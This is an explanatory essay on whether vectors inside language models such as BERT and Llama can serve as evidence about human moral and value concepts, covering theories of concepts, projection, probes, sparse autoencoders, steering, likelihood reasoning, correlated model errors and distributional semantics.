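# Language model representations as evidence about human concepts and values

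## Human concepts and the vectors inside a language model

Language models are computer programs that learn to predict text. The text they learn from contains many value words, which people use to praise and blame, as when they call a decision unfair or a joke cruel. A trained model turns each stretch of text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and researchers compare these vectors with the judgements that people give in surveys. Some researchers hope to learn about human concepts this way, while others want to know whether an AI system sorts actions into good and harmful ones as people do. Both projects need an account of how vectors relate to concepts, and philosophers disagree about what a concept is.

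In an early study, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, a language model trained mainly on English books and English Wikipedia. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", took the vector that BERT computes for each question, and found the single line along which these vectors varied most. Any phrase's position on this line gave it a score, scaled so that "killing people" scored −1. Separately, 29 students and 234 online participants answered similar moral questions with yes or no. The scores correlated with the answers at 0.78 for the students and 0.79 for the online group, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. "Killing time" scored 0.4, on the opposite side of the scale from "killing people", and the participants also put the two on opposite sides.

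The line also misplaces some deeds badly. "Eating meat" gets −0.6, the same as "stealing a friend's girlfriend", although the students split evenly on eating meat and most of the online participants approved of it. "Helping old people" gets only 0.1, although almost everyone had said yes to it. The line depends on which verbs are used to construct it. When the team drew verbs at random, the resulting line correlated only moderately with the human answers, or not at all.

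This result could be evidence about people, about BERT, or about neither. BERT learned only from human writing, which suggests that the result reflects human norms, but Schramowski and colleagues say that those norms come from an unknown group of writers. The vectors belong to BERT, but a line that a researcher can draw through them may play no part in what BERT does. The result may also tell us little about either, because the team chose verbs that an earlier study had already ranked as good, bad or neutral, and took the test verbs from the same study. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the researchers' own sorting. That sorting cannot explain the whole result, because a ranking of verbs would not distinguish killing time from killing people.

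### What a concept is

A concept here is whatever a person uses to sort things, such as into fair and unfair, and to reason about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes the rival theories of what concepts are. In the oldest theory, a concept is a definition, a set of simpler conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. For example, something is a bachelor if and only if it is an unmarried man. The theory is attractive because the same conditions explain how people learn a concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But philosophers have produced very few definitions that survive scrutiny. Knowledge was traditionally defined as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier challenged that definition in 1963, and dozens of papers later there is still no agreed replacement. Psychologists also object that the theory doesn't explain why people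 classify apples as fruit faster than plums and judge them to be more typical.

Prototype theory starts from these effects and holds that a thing falls under a concept if it has enough of a cluster of properties, even if it lacks some. This fits quick judgements well but slower ones badly. Most people, including children, say that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog. Prototypes also combine poorly. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, but nothing in their prototypes of a pet or a fish accounts for this.

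The altered dog is easier to explain if a concept gets its content from its role in a person's wider theory of a subject, a view philosophers call the theory theory. Children who insist that the animal is a dog have a rough theory of biology in which hidden properties count for more than looks. But no two people hold quite the same theory, so it is hard to explain how they could share a concept, or how one person could keep a concept while changing their mind.

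Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and others who share Wittgenstein's doubts about mental representations, treat a concept as an ability rather than an item in the mind. On this view, to have the concept of a cat is to be able to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. They argue that an inner symbol for "cat" would itself need interpreting, so it explains nothing. Critics reply that the ability needs explaining too, presumably by what goes on inside the person. Pluralists hold that a single concept can have several of these structures, each serving a different function.

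The choice between these accounts affects what a vector could show. A graded score on a line looks a good deal like closeness to a prototype and much less like a definition, which a thing either meets or doesn't. Someone who favours the theory view would want to know how "fair" connects with "deserve", "promise" and "equal", which a single line doesn't show. If concepts are abilities, the model's performance across many cases is what counts, and its vectors matter only so far as they explain that performance.

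Conceptual analysis is the attempt to say what falls under a concept and why. Philosophers usually test a proposed answer against cases. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks Cephalus whether justice is simply "truth-telling and paying back what one has received". Suppose a friend lends you weapons while he is in his right mind, then goes mad and demands them back. Socrates argues that it would not be just to return them, or to tell him nothing but the truth. Cephalus agrees, so the definition fails. His heir Polemarchus then proposes that justice is giving each person what is due, which turns out to mean benefiting friends and harming enemies. Socrates objects that people often misjudge who their friends are, and so would help bad people and harm good ones. Polemarchus has to amend his definition.

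In the argument about the weapons, the definition implies a verdict on the case, people give the opposite verdict, and so the definition does not capture what they mean by justice. The second step is a claim about people, and Socrates assumes that everyone would agree with it. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe the current dispute over how to establish such claims. Frank Jackson, who defends the method, agrees that it is an empirical question what intuitions people have, but thinks that a philosopher can generally answer it by consulting their own or by trying cases on students. Experimental philosophers prefer controlled questionnaires. If a model's vectors carried reliable information about how people judge cases, they would be another source of evidence on this question. But they would not settle what the judgements themselves are evidence of. Some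 philosophers think the judgements show only how people use a word such as "knowledge", and others think they show what knowledge is.

Value concepts also differ from concepts like "spoon" in that to apply one is to evaluate. Classifying a deed as wrong, for example, means judging against it. The words "right", "bad" and "ought" do little more than evaluate, and philosophers call the concepts they express thin. *Thick Ethical Concepts* (Vayrynen 2016) explains that thick concepts, such as those expressed by "kind", "courageous", "selfish" and "cruel", involve both evaluation and a substantial amount of description. To call a joke cruel is to condemn it, but also to convey that it hurt someone and that the teller either did not mind this or enjoyed it. Philosophers disagree about how the evaluation and the description fit together. This matters in practice for anyone who measures vectors,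 because a direction that separates cruel deeds from kind ones might track the condemnation, the suffering, or some mixture of both.

### From text to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how they work. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The starting vector for "it" is the same in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, with more weight on the tokens that matter in the context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can carry information about "class" into the vector for "it". Each layer refines the previous layer's vectors, and after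 the last layer the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector, or list of numbers, that the model computes at one layer for one piece of text, called a token. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among other models. This model has 28 layers and computes 3,584 numbers per token at each layer, or about 100,000 per token in total. The study uses only the vectors at the last token of the prompt. This is a common choice because that token's vector can include information from everything before it, and the model computes its answer from it. Other researchers average the vectors over all the tokens.

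The numbers depend on weights, which training adjusts. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a corpus that often runs to trillions of words, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm changes the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The result is a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it first on prompts paired with suitable responses and then on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones.

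Pretraining draws on a vast and mixed population of writers, while post-training adds the preferences of one company and the people it hires, so it matters which stage a model's moral concepts come from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral theme: care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In every base model, the vectors for posts on each theme already differed measurably from those for posts about mere social norms, so at least some moral structure comes from ordinary text. The differences were modest, however. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the reported floor for all 35 pairings of model and theme was only 0.55. Post-training then changed the pattern unevenly, sharpening the care theme in one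 Llama model and blurring all five themes in one of the Qwen models.

### Directions, features and interventions

A *direction* is a line through the space of activations along which researchers think some attribute varies, for example from morally bad to morally good. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations for a set of bad examples from the average for a set of good ones, as Yu and colleagues did with short moral scenarios. Researchers usually then rescale the difference to length 1 to keep only its orientation.

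A *projection* is a number that measures how far an item's activation lies along a direction. For an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and a direction $\mathbf{v}$ of length 1, it is $s = \mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

Suppose a model has only two numbers per activation. The good deeds are helping a neighbour, at (5, 5), and returning a wallet, at (3, 5), and the bad deeds are stealing a bicycle, at (2, 0), and mocking a child, at (0, 2). The good average is (4, 5) and the bad average is (1, 1). Subtracting the bad average from the good gives (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the good–bad direction, (0.6, 0.8). Telling a white lie, which was not used to find the direction, is at (3, 2), so its projection onto the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4.

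| Deed | Activation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a neighbour | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| Returning a wallet | (3, 5) | 5.8 |
| Telling a white lie | (3, 2) | 3.4 |
| Mocking a child | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| Stealing a bicycle | (2, 0) | 1.2 |

The halfway point between the good average (6.4) and the bad average (1.4) is 3.9, so the white lie, at 3.4, falls slightly on the bad side. A score has moral meaning here only in comparison with the scores of other deeds, so it doesn't matter that this one is above zero. Projection also discards much of the information about a deed. A deed at (1, 3.5) would also score 3.4, however much it differed from a white lie in other respects, and real activations can differ in thousands more dimensions.

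The same arithmetic gives results in real models well beyond BERT. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad or great and terrible. They projected 360 words onto each direction and compared the projections with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. In both Llama models they tested, the correlation was positive on every scale, ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. A correlation of 0.3 means that the projections account for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

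*Cosine similarity* compares two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For directions of length 1, it equals the projection of one onto the other. If the invented model had a polite–rude direction at (0.8, 0.6), its cosine similarity with the good–bad direction would be 0.96. Projection would then barely distinguish politeness from goodness, and the white lie would score 3.6 on one and 3.4 on the other.

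A *probe* is a simple classifier, or a direction, that researchers fit to activations to detect an attribute they chose in advance. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) uses a probe to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. The probe learns one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in an activation, and together these weights form a direction. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not rely on it.

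A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does not start from a chosen attribute. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx f_1\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + \mathbf{b}$$

Each $\mathbf{d}$ is a dictionary item, each $f$ is how strongly that item is active, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. For any one text, most of the strengths are zero. Researchers use this decomposition because single neurons in a model tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that the model stores more attributes than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other.

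A *feature* is one item in such a dictionary. To label it, researchers look at the texts that activate it most; Yu and colleagues had another language model draft the descriptions and people check them. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss it at length in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. This feature is active when a text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language or paraphrase, and when the model receives a picture of it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field uses "feature" both for a part of the model and for the thing in the world that this part stands for. Here it always means the part of the model, which may or may not correspond to part of anyone's concept.

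*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations as it runs, to see how the output changes. Adding twice the good–bad direction to the white lie moves it from (3, 2) to (4.2, 3.6), among the good deeds, and raises its projection from 3.4 to 5.4. When researchers set the Golden Gate feature to ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. The results for value words are less clear. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of phrases that differed morally, or in prudence, manners, taste or evidence, or only in how good some thing or situation was. In every model, adding one direction shifted all of these verdicts alike. A direction that sorts deeds as people do may therefore represent better and worse in general, rather than anything specifically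 moral.

*Ablation* is the opposite operation. It subtracts the activation's whole component along a direction to test what the model loses without it. This moves the white lie to (0.96, −0.72), where its good–bad projection is zero. Liga and colleagues ablated a direction tied to moral words. In seven of the eight models they tested, the preference for the morally better phrase of a pair (such as comforting a crying child over mocking one) dropped by 2 to 11 per cent, and preferences in the other kinds of pair dropped less or not at all. So something specific to morality does contribute to the preference, but only a little.

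### Learning about people and checking a model

Researchers use these measurements in two ways, and the first is to learn about people from a model. Yu and colleagues propose using models to test ideas about the structure of human moral thought. Psychologists disagree about whether all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm or whether care, loyalty, sanctity and other concerns are separate. The team found separate directions for these concerns and counts this as evidence that they are separate in people. The inference works only if training on text preserves the structure of the writers' concepts and the researchers' choice of examples doesn't create the structure they find.

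The other use is to check a model, with human judgements as the standard. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that auditing a model for directions such as true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous could become simpler if they all lie within a small part of the activation space. An auditor need not care how the directions arose, as long as they govern the model's behaviour, including in situations that no survey covered.

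The same score can be interpreted differently under the two uses. BERT's −0.6 for eating meat could interest someone who studies people, because the writers of its training text may mention meat mostly when they argue about it. The score could also be an accident of the verbs used to define the line. A survey cannot settle which explanation is right, because the people surveyed are not the people who wrote the training text. For an auditor, the score is an error under either explanation, provided that the people surveyed are the ones whose judgement the model should match. The students and the online participants gave different answers about meat, so the model could not have matched both groups.

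## What would make a model's representation evidence

BERT's low score for eating meat would be evidence that people object to it if such a low score would be unlikely without that objection. The general principle is the law of likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, a finding supports one hypothesis over a rival if and only if the finding is more probable under that hypothesis than under the rival. The ratio of these two probabilities, called likelihoods, measures how strong the support is.

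Suppose researchers want to know whether most people think it fairer to pay workers by the hour than to pay them all the same. They find a fair–unfair direction in a model's activations, and hourly pay has the higher projection. Before looking, they gave the hypothesis that people favour hourly pay a probability of 0.5. They judge that this result had a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

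$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

Suppose instead that they built the direction from articles about unpaid overtime, so that hourly pay would probably score high whatever most people think. Both likelihoods are then 0.8, so the same high score leaves the probability at 0.5 and the researchers learn nothing from it.

A sceptic who started at 0.1 would end at only 0.18 with the original likelihoods. Some statisticians, called likelihoodists, therefore want scientists to report the ratio and leave the starting probabilities to their readers. Others, in the tradition of Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, reject this account of evidence. In *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, Vieland (2016) discusses Ian Hacking's objection that a given ratio need not mean the same strength of evidence in different applications, and argues that calibration can fix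 this. For most questions about language models, knowing whether the ratio is above 1 would already be progress.

Researchers can estimate the two likelihoods by testing a method on cases where they already know how people respond. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace experimental participants with language models. In the largest, Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83 per cent of the cases where people showed none. At those upper figures, a model is about as likely to show an effect when people don't as when they do. The second figure may slightly overstate the models' errors, because small human studies miss some real effects. Still, a claim that a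 direction matches human judgement needs both rates, not only a high rate of successful matches.

### Three roles for a model

A model can serve as a summary of written usage, a simulated speaker or a measuring instrument, and it must be accurate about different things in each role.

*Modelling Language* (Grindrod 2024) defends a version of the digest view. It takes a language model to be a scientific model of a public language (the conventions a community shares), not of any speaker's mind. Conventions show up in what people write, so a system that learns to predict a huge body of writing should pick them up, along with plenty of other things. Researchers can then study the system in place of the language, much as ecologists study equations in place of the fish in the Adriatic. They have to say which parts of the system stand for which parts of the language, and they need independent evidence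 for the connection. Such evidence exists for a network that recognises melanomas from photographs, because doctors already know how melanomas look, but there is much less of it for a direction labelled "fair". *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (2021) proposes the name "corpus model" instead, on the grounds that it better reflects where these systems come from and what they contain. A digest is evidence about a community only if its training text represents that community's usage, and even then it may reveal little about what any one member thinks.

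A simulated speaker answers questions as a person of some chosen kind would. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, describes how this can succeed or fail. When researchers asked GPT-4 to play an adult from the United States or South Korea, it reproduced known personality differences between the two countries, which the older GPT-3.5 had failed to do. A simulation must also reproduce how much people vary, but in six of 14 psychology studies, a version of GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time. That uniformity would be a serious fault in a study of fairness, where disagreement is part of what researchers want to understand. The model's knowledge also stops at a fixed date, and post-training can shift its opinions towards those of liberal, richer and better-educated people.

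To serve as an instrument, a model needs only representations that vary with people's concepts in a known way, even if the model doesn't resemble a speaker. Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential – and the pitfalls – of using pre-trained language models*, call the assumed connection a linking hypothesis. One such hypothesis is that people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when a model's vectors for those numbers are more similar. Under this hypothesis, models reproduce several well-known patterns in human response times.

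Instruments can agree where people have calibrated them and disagree elsewhere. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, compares thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water. All three agree at 0 and 100 degrees, but when the mercury thermometer reads 25, the alcohol one reads 22 and the water one reads 5.

### The argument in premises

In any of these roles, the inference from a model's activations to human concepts depends on several premises:

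1. How people use a word carries information about the concept they express with it.
2. Training preserves this information in the model.
3. The researchers' tools read the information off the activations and do not put it there.
4. Agreement with people where researchers can check licenses trust where they cannot.
5. Facts about how people use words bear on the analysis of concepts.

A psychologist needs only the first four, while a philosopher who wants to analyse fairness needs the fifth as well. Checking an AI requires another:

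6. The concept that researchers read off is the one that guides the model's choices.

An auditor can do without premises 1, 2 and 5, which concern where the model got its concept and whether philosophers can use it.

The usual support for premise 1 is the distributional hypothesis that words with similar patterns of use have similar meanings (Grindrod, 2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*). Even if this is true of meaning, a concept may include things people seldom write down because everyone takes them for granted.

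Training can distort the human concepts that a model learns from text. Ku, Campbell and colleagues point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) that models trained to predict text do better when the right answer is common text, even if frequency should be irrelevant. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. A model's representation of "fair" might similarly reflect stock phrases such as "fair enough" more than people's considered views about justice.

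A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from a stock of reusable items, but its success at this does not show that the items are parts of a meaning. Grindrod compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns will be identical, and you can recombine them to make different words, but you learn nothing from them about what the words mean. Grindrod does count it in favour of the autoencoder's items that people can often interpret them.

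Small losses under the first three premises add up. Suppose that word use, training and the researchers' tools each pass on a yes-or-no fact about people correctly nine times in ten, with independent errors. The final reading is correct if there are no errors or exactly two, since two errors cancel out. This has probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.756, so the likelihood ratio is 0.756 to 0.244, or about 3. A single step with the same error rate would give a ratio of 9.

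Premise 4 lets a study draw conclusions beyond its own survey. Shah and Varma are fairly optimistic about it, because a model's success at predicting human behaviour on many tasks builds confidence about the next one. Hullman and colleagues call this strategy "validate-then-simulate" and argue that it doesn't guarantee valid conclusions, even when the model's errors are small. For example, a model might slightly overestimate how much one party's supporters give to charity and slightly underestimate how much the other's give. Its average error could be zero, but its estimates would still show a difference between the parties that doesn't exist. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90 per cent accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. The model may also have been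 trained on the test cases, which would make its success on them a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Only one of the 53 studies in a recent review compared models with people on new scenarios. *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest and Martin, 2023) more broadly questions drawing conclusions about the mind from a model's humanlike performance.

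Researchers can partly remedy this by listing in advance all the cases they care about, drawing some at random and asking people about them. The error rate on the sample is a fair estimate for the whole list, even if the model had memorised some of the cases. But it doesn't measure errors on cases outside the list, and auditors often worry about situations nobody has thought of.

Grindrod sees an opportunity in premise 5, since models let researchers study a vast amount of actual usage without relying on philosophers' intuitions or questionnaires. Someone who wants to know what justice is, and not what people mean by "just", could accept everything up to that point and still find it irrelevant. Premise 6 raises a separate problem, since a successful probe may detect something that the model doesn't use. Lin adds that a probe can fail because the model stores the information in a form that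 the probe can't detect, so a failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

These premises don't include the claim that models represent meaning the way people do. Grindrod distinguishes a bold view from a weak one. The bold view, which Grindrod attributes to Steven Piantadosi, is that the success of language models is good reason to think their picture of meaning is broadly right. As Grindrod interprets that picture, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. The weak view, which Grindrod adopts, is that the picture is worth studying. The models' success might make it somewhat more credible, and we might learn from it even if it is false.

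The bold view needs the success of language models to support their picture of meaning. Under the law of likelihood, it does so only if the models would have been less likely to succeed had that picture been wrong. Noam Chomsky and others argue that similar models would do just as well on invented languages that no human child could learn. If they are right, the models' success is weak evidence about how human minds handle language. It could still be good evidence about public usage, which is all that the digest role requires.

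### Redundancy, dependence and outside standards

Even if all the premises hold, a model could add little when researchers can simply ask people. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues, who combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 decisions predicted by a language model. The combined data were at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions, so it took at least about 78 predictions to add as much precision as one more human decision. The gain was small partly because the model predicted people imperfectly, and partly because people are hard for any method to predict.

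Researchers need human data to find out how far to trust a model, and once they have enough of it they may not need the model. A model is most useful where no survey is possible, such as for learning how people used "fair" a century ago, but its errors are also hardest to check there. Using a model to suggest what to ask people next is safer. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects. Auditors have much less reason to worry that studying the model is redundant, because surveying people cannot show what a model represents.

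Another way to strengthen the evidence is to consult several models, but models trained on overlapping text are not independent witnesses. If $n$ models make errors with an average correlation of $r$, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Ten models whose errors correlate at 0.9 count as 10/9.1, or about 1.1. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed $1/r$.

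Real correlations are lower than 0.9 but still high enough to matter. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority verdict of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. Kohli credits the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish.

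| Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas models of the same accuracy with independent errors would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, the errors of three models correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. These figures all concern answers, and models' representations of "fair" could be more or less correlated than that.

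Shared training text is one likely cause of the similarity between models' representations. According to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), models such as Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and full independence is unattainable at this scale. Shared design also matters. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that internal representations were more similar between untrained models (0.864 on its similarity scale) than between trained ones (0.612), so two models can look alike before either has learned anything about human language. Some researchers still interpret the similarity between trained models as a sign that they are converging on the structure of reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that the similarity fits equally well with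 the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

Agreement between models can still show that a result is not an accident of one training run, but not that their shared training text represents people fairly. More varied models help somewhat. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the effective number of models rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A small human survey may help more, because its errors have different causes.

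Surveys and models can also conflict. Suppose hourly pay scores as fairer than equal pay along a model's fair–unfair direction, while most survey respondents say the opposite. Someone studying people might conclude that the respondents gave the answer that sounded generous and that their writing reveals what they really think. An auditor might conclude that the model has the wrong concept of fairness. The disagreement alone cannot support both conclusions, because the first requires the model to be more reliable than the survey and the second requires the reverse.

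The dispute has to be settled with evidence from outside it, such as how people actually divide money among workers in an experiment. This evidence has weaknesses too, since people might split the money equally just to avoid an argument. Human data are also noisy, and Hullman and colleagues warn against treating any single study as the truth about human behaviour. Researchers can allow for some of the noise by asking the same people twice. Park and colleagues built simulations of 1,000 people from long interviews and compared each simulation's survey answers with that person's own. The simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. It would be unreasonable to fault a model for missing answers that people don't give consistently.

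An auditor can partly settle the matter by decision, because a company or a government can declare that a model should match a certain group's judgements, just as physicists could have adopted the mercury thermometer as their standard by convention. Someone studying people can't do this, because declaring the survey or the model correct would not change what people mean by "fair".

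## What word use reveals about concepts

Two linguists in the 1950s helped develop the idea that word use carries information about concepts. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), Zellig Harris asked whether language has a structure defined only by which elements occur together, and treated this structure as separate from one based on meaning. J.R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". The distributional hypothesis connects a word's distribution with its meaning, so researchers can estimate how close two words are in meaning by comparing the contexts in which they occur.

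Harris and Firth meant different things by context. Brunila and LaViolette, in *What company do words keep?*, find that Harris's theory deals only with relations among linguistic forms, while Firth's also includes the cultural setting in which people speak. Written text preserves linguistic context much better than cultural context. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, adds that Wittgenstein, whom linguists often cite for the idea that meaning is use, counted non-linguistic activities as part of use. When a parent cuts a cake into equal slices and says "that's fair", the cutting is part of how the word is used, but only the sentence could end up in a collection of texts.

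Some psychologists go further and take the hypothesis to describe how human minds organise meaning, as *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* notes. Premise 1 doesn't need this claim, because it would be enough if people with different concepts tended to write differently.

### From counts to vectors

Suppose that in a small collection of texts, three words occur near "decision", "punishment" and "hair" this many times:

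| | decision | punishment | hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| just | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| blond | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Each row is a vector, and the cosine similarity of two rows is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For "fair" and "just", the lengths are 9 and 5, so the similarity is

$$\frac{6 \times 3 + 6 \times 4 + 3 \times 0}{9 \times 5} \approx 0.93$$

The similarity between "fair" and "blond" is 15/45, or about 0.33, so "fair" is much nearer to "just". Its similarity to "blond" comes entirely from the three occurrences of "fair" near "hair". Without them, its similarity would be 0.99 to "just" and 0 to "blond".

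In a collection of romantic novels, the counts for "fair" might instead be 2, 3 and 6. If the other rows stayed the same, "fair" would score 0.51 with "just" and 0.86 with "blond". This could happen simply because the novelists often write about hair, even if their concept of fairness is an ordinary one.

Early systems worked from counts like these, with many more context words. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues introduced word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict missing words from the text around them. Its weights between the input and the middle layer include a set of numbers for each word, which researchers use as the word's vector. Grindrod reports that these vectors do better than counts on tests of similarity and use fewer numbers per word. They are still distributional, because the network learns only from which words occur where.

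Word2vec gives each word one vector, so "fair" has the same vector in "fair trial" and "fair hair". Transformers largely avoid this problem because they give "fair" different activations in the two phrases. Most of the first studies by philosophers and psychologists to test the distributional hypothesis used one vector per word.

### Scales between opposites

A single similarity score doesn't show which features two things share. Dolphins and alligators are about the same size, but alligators are far more dangerous. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, tried to separate such features by projecting words onto lines between opposites. They used GloVe, a model similar to word2vec, trained on about 42 billion words of web text. For size, they subtracted each of the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from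 each of those for "large", "big" and "huge", then averaged the nine differences to get a line from small to large. An animal's predicted size was its position along that line.

They ran 52 such tests, each pairing a category, such as animals or professions, with a scale, and compared the projections with the average ratings of 25 people. The median correlation was 0.47. The results varied widely:

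| Items | Scale | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First names | gender | 0.94 |
| Animals | size | 0.67 |
| First names | intelligence | 0.65 |
| Mythological creatures | valence (good or bad) | 0.64 |
| Animals | danger | 0.60 |
| Professions | valence (good or bad) | 0.38 |
| Animals | intelligence | 0.08 |
| Animals | weight | 0.07 |

The contrast between size and weight is hard to explain by what people know, since anyone who knows elephants are big also knows they are heavy. The problem may be the words that mark the ends of the scale. "Heavy" and "light" have many other uses, as in "heavy traffic" and "light blue", and these could interfere as "fair hair" did above. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence that people lack a concept, or even that they don't write about it.

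The result for first names raises a different worry. People can rate names for intelligence when asked, and their ratings agree with the vectors, but few would say on reflection that a name makes its bearer clever. Both the ratings and the vectors presumably reflect stereotypes about people with those names. If a concept is whatever people use to sort things, these stereotypes may be part of the concept of intelligence, but a philosopher analysing intelligence would want to leave them out.

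The agreement extends beyond a few obvious cases. In the 32 tests with statistically significant results, the median correlation was 0.61, and it fell to 0.47 when Grand and colleagues removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings. People's ratings of the remaining items were less consistent, which would lower the correlation for any method. Kozlowski and Boutyline later applied the same basic procedure to the activations of Llama models.

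### Does "cause" carry blame?

Philosophers who make claims about ordinary language usually rely on their own sense of what people say, perhaps with the help of a dictionary or a web search. Bluhm (2013) argues in *Don't Ask, Look! Linguistic Corpora as a Tool for Conceptual Analysis* that they should test such claims against corpora, which are searchable collections of text that linguists compile to study language. The people who wrote these texts were not answering a philosopher's question, so the question's wording could not have influenced them.

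Sytsma, Bluhm and colleagues applied this to causation in *Causal Attributions and Corpus Analysis*. In a well-known experiment by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a secretary's desk, and later the secretary has none left to write down an important message. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors aren't. Participants were more inclined to say that the professor caused the problem than that the assistant did, although both had done the same thing. When Sytsma and others ran a version without the rule, participants tended to deny that the professor caused it. Most philosophers, by contrast, think that saying one thing caused another simply describes a relation between them.

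Hitchcock and Knobe explain this while keeping the descriptive concept. They think people look for a cause by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that when someone has broken a rule, people first imagine the rule being followed. If so, it should make no difference whether the outcome is good or bad. Sytsma and Livengood instead think that saying someone caused an outcome usually means holding them responsible for it. People assign responsibility more readily for bad outcomes than for good ones, so on this view they should talk about someone causing an outcome mostly when the outcome is bad.

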